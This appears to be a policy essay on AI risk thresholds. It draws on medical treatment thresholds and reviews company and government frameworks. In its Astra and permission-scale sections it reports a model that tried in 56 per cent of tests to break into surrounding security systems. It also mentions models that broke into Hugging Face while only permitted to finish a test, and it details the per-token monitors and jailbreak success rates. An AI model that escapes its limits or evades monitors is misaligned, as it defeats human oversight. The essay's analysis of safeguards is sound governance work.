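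California has chosen a lighter approach with its frontier AI law, SB 53, which lets developers design their own risk management but requires them to publish it, and gives public bodies some power to check their claims. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this as a way to gather evidence before fixing rules that may soon be out of date. They accept that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it hears about serious incidents. Until then, the state relies more on trusting developers than on checking their claims, and the companies still choose their own thresholds.

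The report's list of contributors illustrates how hard it is to find independent experts. One of its writers now works at Anthropic and one of its advisers at OpenAI. The report properly discloses this and notes that both finished their work on it before they moved. But Cosgrove found the same gap in the DSM rules, which let panel members return to industry when their term ended. An expert who hopes to work for a company next year may be as careful not to offend it as one who consults for it now.

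The third proposal relies on auditors. In September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed voluntary commitments with the White House. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of that month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what to audit against.

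Who chooses and pays the auditor may matter more than the deadline. In a randomised trial published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied auditors who measured factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally hired their own auditors, and a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had some readings checked again. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories went on to pollute less. There are far fewer AI developers than factories, and far fewer people who can test their models, but a common fund and repeat checks would be possible with six companies.

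None of these proposals would by itself show whether commercial interest affects ratings. Moynihan and colleagues could not answer that question for medicine because they had no independent panels to compare. In AI, a company's staff and an independent team could separately rate the same test results, with the models' names removed, and a third party could count how often the company chose the lower danger level. Suppose they rated 20 models and disagreed on six, and the company gave the lower rating on five of those six. Even if neither side tended to rate lower than the other, the company would give the lower rating on at least five of six about 11 per cent of the time. Several companies would therefore have to take part to distinguish bias from chance.

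## What happens when a level triggers an action

Doctors and AI developers often have to act before they are certain. A doctor may suspect appendicitis but be unable to confirm it, and a company may suspect that a model is dangerous but have no test that can show whether it is. In 1975, two American doctors, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, published a rule for such decisions that gives the probability of disease at which treatment becomes worthwhile.

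### The treatment threshold

Let p be the probability that a patient has the disease, B the benefit of treating someone who has it, and H the harm of treating someone who does not. On average, treatment gains p × B and costs (1 − p) × H. The gain exceeds the cost when

p > H ÷ (H + B)

If needless treatment does one unit of harm and needed treatment does nine units of good, the threshold for treating is a probability of illness of 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 per cent. A doctor who treats 100 patients, each with an 11 per cent chance of being ill, will on average treat 89 people needlessly. Together they lose 89 units, but the 11 who are ill gain 99.

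The threshold depends on the treatment as well as the disease. If an operation for the same disease had an H of 4 and a B of 6, its threshold would be 40 per cent. A patient with a 20 per cent chance of having the disease should therefore get the drug but not the operation.

AI safeguards also differ in what they cost and what they prevent. The numbers below are invented.

| Safeguard | Harm if needless (H) | Benefit if needed (B) | Act above |
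|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring of users | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Access for vetted users only | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Stopping development | 60 | 90 | 40% |

One scale cannot suit every safeguard, because different safeguards are justified at different degrees of risk. A company that saw a 20 per cent chance that its model could help somebody make a weapon should monitor users and restrict access, but could carry on developing the model. If one level triggered monitoring, access restrictions and a halt to development, it would come too late for monitoring or too early for the halt. More levels would help only if each one fell at the right point for some safeguard.

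In 1980 Pauker and Kassirer extended the rule to cases where a doctor can test first. Suppose the test costs nothing, detects 90 per cent of sick patients and wrongly flags 20 per cent of healthy ones. If H is 1 and B is 9, the doctor should do nothing below a probability of about 2 per cent, test between 2 and 47 per cent, and treat without testing above that. If the test detected only half of sick patients, the doctor should treat without testing above about 15 per cent, because relying on negative results would leave too many sick people untreated. Capability tests can also miss abilities when elicitation is weak, which is a reason to apply safeguards before testing is complete.

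Nobody has good estimates of H, B or p for an AI catastrophe, so the formula cannot give a real threshold. But it shows why two honest people can agree about a model and still disagree about what to do. A company pays most of the cost of its safeguards but receives only part of the benefit. If it counted only three of the nine units of benefit, its threshold would rise from 10 to 25 per cent.

### Throat cancers that moved from stage IV to stage I

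Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes many cancers of the tonsils and the base of the tongue. These cancers respond well to treatment, even though they have often spread to lymph nodes in the neck by the time a patient sees a doctor. Byrd and Greene list separate staging by HPV status among the main innovations of the eighth American edition.

Suppose a man has a 3 cm tumour in his tonsil and cancer in two small nodes on the same side of his neck. The seventh edition would have placed him in stage IVA. If HPV caused the tumour, the eighth edition places him in stage I.

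Survival data supported the move. In 2016 O'Sullivan and colleagues published a study of 1,907 patients with HPV-related throat cancer from seven centres. Under the old stages, five-year survival was 88 per cent in stage I and 81 per cent in stage IVA, so the stages barely separated these patients. The researchers' three new groups had five-year survival of 85, 78 and 53 per cent.

Specialists nevertheless warned doctors not to reduce treatment solely because the stage was lower. Most patients in these studies had received intensive treatment, often radiotherapy with the drug cisplatin, which can damage hearing and make swallowing difficult. Because their survival rates reflected that treatment, they didn't show whether less would have been enough.

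Two randomised trials published in 2019 kept the radiotherapy but replaced cisplatin with cetuximab, which doctors hoped would be gentler. In the trial by Gillison and colleagues, five-year survival was 78 per cent with cetuximab and 85 per cent with cisplatin. In the trial by Mehanna and colleagues, two-year survival was 89 per cent with cetuximab and 97.5 per cent with cisplatin. Severe side effects were about equally common with either drug. The trials began before the eighth edition came into use, so they were not a response to the new stages. But if doctors had read "stage I" as permission to drop cisplatin, some patients would probably have died as a result.

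A cancer stage predicts how patients will do under usual care, but it does not give B in the formula, the benefit they would lose without that care. Likewise, a model's low incident rate under heavy safeguards would not justify moving it to a lower level with weaker safeguards.

### Autism levels and disability funding in Australia

DSM-5 grades autism by how much support a person needs. Level 1 means "requiring support", level 2 "requiring substantial support" and level 3 "requiring very substantial support". In the manual, the American Psychiatric Association advised against using these levels to decide who is eligible for services.

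Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme, which began in 2013 and pays for individual support, used autism severity levels to help decide who was eligible, although the levels were not intended for this. Under its access lists, a specialist's diagnosis of autism at level 2 or 3 was generally enough to meet the disability requirement. A person at level 1 had to provide further evidence of how much autism limited their daily life. A clinician deciding between levels 1 and 2 therefore knew that the choice could affect whether a family got help.

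No published study seems to have rated the same children with and without this incentive, so nobody knows how far diagnoses shifted towards level 2. The best evidence that funding can influence such judgements is a survey of paediatricians and child psychiatrists in Queensland, which Skellern, McDowell and Schluter published in 2005, before the scheme existed. More than half said they had leaned towards an autism diagnosis in uncertain cases so that a child could get help at school, and about a third said they had done so to help a family get a carer's allowance. The survey concerned whether a child had autism at all, but a choice between two vaguely worded levels gives a clinician at least as much discretion.

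In 2023 Maathu Ranjan, a researcher at the Australian National University, argued that the insurance scheme was a plausible reason autism diagnoses had risen faster in Australia than elsewhere. The evidence is indirect because countries also differ in public awareness and access to specialists, and a count of diagnoses does not show whether the levels assigned changed.

Even a clear shift towards level 2 could have an innocent cause. Suppose a clinic assesses 100 children, of whom 50 are at level 1 and 50 are at level 2 or 3. The families of 50 more children with substantial needs then seek an assessment because funding is available. The share at level 2 or 3 rises from 50 to 67 per cent, although no clinician has changed a judgement. Clinicians may also have understated children's needs when the level made no difference, and started recording them properly once it did.

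The levels are also defined loosely enough that two clinicians could disagree in good faith. Weitlauf and colleagues found in 2014 that a child's apparent severity could depend on whether researchers looked at autism symptoms, intellectual ability or everyday skills. To test whether funding influences the choice of level, researchers could give clinicians the same anonymous case files and tell only a randomly chosen half of the clinicians that level 2 brings funding. If that half chose level 2 more often, the funding would be the likely cause.

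The same test would work for AI. Evaluators could rate the same results with and without knowing that a High rating would delay a release.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied its third level of protections, ASL-3, on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In its announcement, Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional" and explained that it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for every earlier model, that the model could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had not concluded that Claude Opus 4 needed the protections.

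One of the tests gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the Claude Opus 4 system card, people with ordinary internet access scored about 25 per cent on average, and people who also had the model with its safeguards removed scored about 63 per cent, roughly 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had estimated that the risk would stay acceptable up to a ratio of 2.8. The result was below that limit but close enough to be worrying, particularly since each group had only about ten people.

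Under the policy then in force, a model that reached the threshold needed two sets of protections:

- The security standard was meant to stop criminals and other non-state groups from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic reported more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights and a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that held them.
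- The deployment standard was meant to stop users from getting help with weapons. Separate AI classifiers checked users' requests and the model's answers as they appeared and blocked a narrow range of material. Anthropic also monitored for successful ways around the classifiers and paid outsiders to find them.

Research Anthropic had published in February 2025 gives a rough idea of H and B for the classifiers. In tests on an earlier model, the classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get round its safeguards from 86 to 4.4 per cent. They also raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, or about one in 260, and added 24 per cent to computing costs. Because these drawbacks were modest and the stakes were high, the treatment threshold would be low, and acting on an unresolved suspicion was right.

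The system card also shows why a company should separate the two kinds of protection. Anthropic can switch off classifiers that turn out to be unnecessary, but it cannot recover stolen weights. The threshold for better security should therefore usually be lower than the threshold for blocking requests, even if both address the same danger.

Eight days before the activation, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard. Under version 2.2 of its policy, effective 14 May 2025, ASL-3 security no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. The company may have been right that no developer could reliably defend against them. But the change made the standard easier to meet just before the company first had to meet it, while the capability threshold stayed the same. A check for threshold creep should therefore compare the required safeguards as well as the definition of the level.

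### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's first Critical rating also began with a suspicion. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in cyber offence, based on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days. Its framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, even if the company does not plan to release it.

OpenAI acted before the final rating. It moved Astra into isolated test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened protection of its weights. It also paused internal work that did not yet meet the new standard and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release.

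OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes how the monitoring worked. Detectors inspected the model's internal activity at every token and passed anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators, which examined the model's reasoning and actions. If the investigators found a probable breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerted staff. Staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

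In practice, that default is a treatment threshold. Pausing until staff have ruled out a breach will interrupt a good deal of harmless work, but waiting until they have confirmed one would let some real breaches continue. Even without interruptions, monitoring used substantial computing power, which OpenAI estimated at about 20 per cent of that used by the activity it covered.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating. The most persuasive evidence came from a new test. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the flaws in ExploitBench during training, so it built the new test from 20 serious vulnerabilities that had become public more recently, all in V8, the engine that runs code from web pages in Chrome. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also watched Astra build a complete attack on a well-protected browser.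 The attack could take control of a computer when someone opened a web page. In an operating system, Astra combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control.

OpenAI then had to guard against users asking for an attack and against the model starting one on its own. It trained Astra to refuse users' requests for attacks more reliably. The model refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to get round its restrictions on hacking, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A person who could make ten independent attempts would still have about a 59 per cent chance of getting past the refusals at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, but the estimate shows why OpenAI needed the other protections it had behind the refusals, including classifiers and stricter rules for suspicious accounts.

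To test for the second danger, OpenAI gave its models hacking tasks that were very difficult or impossible and left the surrounding security systems open to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into those systems in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never tried. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had designed the test around the Hugging Face incident and trained Astra to respect such limits, so the result may not hold in situations nobody anticipated.

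The company judged these protections sufficient for release. It restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for people who defend computer systems. Other users would get the model with more restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the safeguards could block legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user could review the blocked action and continue, but a program that used the model through OpenAI's developer interface would stop.

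The rating does not explain every delay. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face incident, before it suspected that Astra was Critical. It held back its largest training run for longer, until 28 August, while it raised security standards in response to both events. An outsider therefore can't tell how much the company would have done in response to the rating change alone.

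How OpenAI handled Astra still fits the decision rule fairly well. OpenAI applied reversible restrictions when it had only preliminary evidence, then gathered more evidence before deciding on a release. The last step was the weak point because OpenAI itself judged whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The UK institute ran its later tests without the safeguards, so they could not show whether that judgement was right.

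### Hazard levels set by governments

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would give the first part of this decision to the US government. The proposal names no author and identifies no government body or politician as its source, so there is no basis for treating it as official policy, although it reads like a political programme.

Under the proposal, the standards agency NIST, the national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would work inside AI companies and check safeguards while models were in development. For high-risk military uses, contractors would have to disclose known risks, and those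 that knowingly hid serious ones could face penalties.

The levels are modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Inspectors can measure how much radioactive material a building contains and estimate how far it would spread, but AI lacks comparable measurements. The biosafety comparison is closer, though it does not support a single fixed response to each hazard, because the precautions for an organism can depend on what people do with it. American guidance allowed laboratories to run routine tests on samples that might contain the COVID-19 virus at biosafety level 2, but called for level 3 if they grew the virus.

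Congress is considering similar powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would go furthest by requiring approval before every release of an advanced model. The developer would then have to show that a model was safe, whereas under a power to block, the regulator would have to show that it was dangerous. A model with inconclusive test results could therefore be released under a power to block but not under an approval requirement.

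The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, includes an appendix of principles for grading AI risks and a separate framework for managing the risks of agents.

A government would not have a model to sell, and it could hold every company to the same standard. It would still need to choose H and B, and companies, security agencies and voters could pressure it over that choice. An official level would be harder to change than a company's, and the proposal includes no procedure for revising one.

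### Shared thresholds based on predicting text

In November, OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence, with proof of adequate safeguards required at each threshold. The leading developers would agree on the thresholds among themselves, and the limits would rise as people became more capable and more confident in the safety of AI.

One proposed measure of progress is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. If it improved to one in four, its perplexity would fall to 4. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, urged rival laboratories to adopt perplexity as a common benchmark.

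Perplexity has advantages as a trigger. Developers can calculate it during training, before anyone has built tools around the model, and the result does not depend on how skilfully an evaluator words the instructions. It also keeps changing after a model reaches 100 per cent on ordinary tests. But for comparable scores, companies would have to use the same text and adjust for differences in how their models divide it into tokens. Two models with equal scores could also differ greatly in danger if only one had been trained on virology papers or trained to act as an agent.

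These weaknesses matter less if the score only prompts a closer look, as a raised temperature prompts a doctor to examine a patient. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* describes using perplexity this way, alongside other tests. The first safety check would assess how well people can monitor the model. According to that analysis, OpenAI has not specified the first cut-off or the evidence needed to pass the check.

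Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, read OpenAI's proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His criticism is fair to the current text, because the threshold has no number and so a company cannot break it. But it is too harsh on the principle, because a shared rule would reduce the pressure on a careful company to keep up with a careless one.

### Tiers based on expected harm

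*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo that came out of a meeting of experts at Oxford, proposes classifying systems by the harm they are expected to cause, not by capability alone. It recommends estimating the likelihood and severity of each harm, as engineers do in aviation and nuclear power, and deciding in advance which combinations are acceptable. In one illustration, a 1 per cent chance of serious harm is acceptable but a 5 per cent chance is not.

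Expected harm comes closest to what the treatment rule needs. Suppose a model could help cause an attack that would kill 1,000 people. If the company gives access only to vetted users, the chance of such an attack might be 0.1 per cent a year, or one expected death a year. If anyone can download the model, the chance might be 2 per cent, or 20 expected deaths. The model's capability is the same in both cases, but the second needs much stronger precautions. Anyone using a capability level to choose precautions would therefore also have to consider who has access.

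Caputo and colleagues add that capability tests reveal little about what would happen if a safeguard failed. The memo recommends assessing risk repeatedly, from before the main training run until after release, and drawing on outside bodies that know more than a developer does about criminals and other attackers.

The numbers are difficult to estimate. If experts' estimates of the chance of an attack range from 0.01 to 1 per cent, the expected deaths in the example range from 0.1 to 10, and the same model could fall into any of several tiers. The memo acknowledges that some estimates will be too uncertain to use. In those cases, risk managers would compare the system with written scenarios, and use capability levels only where even scenarios fail. The memo describes cybersecurity as a good place to start because small attacks are common, many victims report them, and attacks should harm poorly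 protected systems before well-protected ones. The Hugging Face incident was the kind of early evidence that this approach would use.

The memo also addresses how much risk society accepts from all developers together. If six companies each ran a 1 per cent annual chance of a disaster, and the risks were independent, the combined annual chance would be nearly 6 per cent. Each company could stay within its own limit while the public faced a total risk that nobody had approved. Benefits belong in the calculation too, though Caputo and colleagues think nobody can yet measure them well enough to weigh them against the risks.

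### Separating capability from permission

A company can also leave a model's capability level alone and limit what the model may do. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, a paper by staff of the oil company ExxonMobil, propose two scales for AI agents:

| Level | What the agent can do | What the organisation lets it do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return a result when called | Carry out single tasks that a person starts |
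| 2 | Reason and give advice | Advise, while people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete set tasks | Act under supervision, with steps people can reverse or contain |
| 4 | Carry out open-ended work from a goal | Act within limits, without approval of each step |
| 5 | Run and adapt a whole operation | Make decisions under policies that people set beforehand |

An agent's capability sets the highest permission it can have. The organisation then lowers the permission until the risk is acceptable, considering how serious a mistake would be and whether anybody could undo it. If the risk is too high even at level 1, the organisation redesigns the application. An agent that writes software may change a shared code repository, because a programmer can restore the previous version, but an equally capable agent should have less freedom to control a chemical plant. Zheng and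 colleagues expect most applications to stay at permission levels 1 to 3.

This lets one scale serve several actions, because the same capability can lead to different permissions in different places. OpenAI did something similar when it gave defenders more of Astra's abilities than it gave other users. But the scheme assumes that an agent will stay within its permission, and the models that broke into Hugging Face had permission only to complete a test. If an agent might ignore or escape its limits, containment has to be as strong as its capability level requires, whatever the organisation permits it to do. The scheme also doesn't protect against stolen weights, because a thief can set new permissions.

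### Safety cases and speed limits

A safety case could replace tiers. Reviewers would ask whether the developer has shown that this model, with these safeguards, is safe enough for this use, rather than which level the model has reached. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Full safety cases are the long-term aim, but OpenAI concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour appears as models become more capable.

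Hospitals already combine general categories with individual judgement in this way. A cancer patient's stage suggests a treatment, and specialists then meet to consider the patient's other illnesses, scans and wishes. A safety case could likewise account for a model that no level describes well. It would also cover behaviour that a capability rating leaves out, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to exceed its instructions.

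But a persuasive document can be wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that it was full of errors and had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft, largely because the people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. An AI company that has spent heavily on a model may start from the same assumption. A safety case therefore needs a reviewer who can reject it, and that reviewer would have less to hold the company to without agreed levels.

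Anthropic's chief executive would also limit the rate of progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. A speed limit would help because levels and safety cases are both useless if a model passes through several levels before anyone has finished assessing the first. It would still require a measure of progress and a numerical limit, and Anthropic's repeated revisions of its own research threshold suggest that both will be hard to choose.
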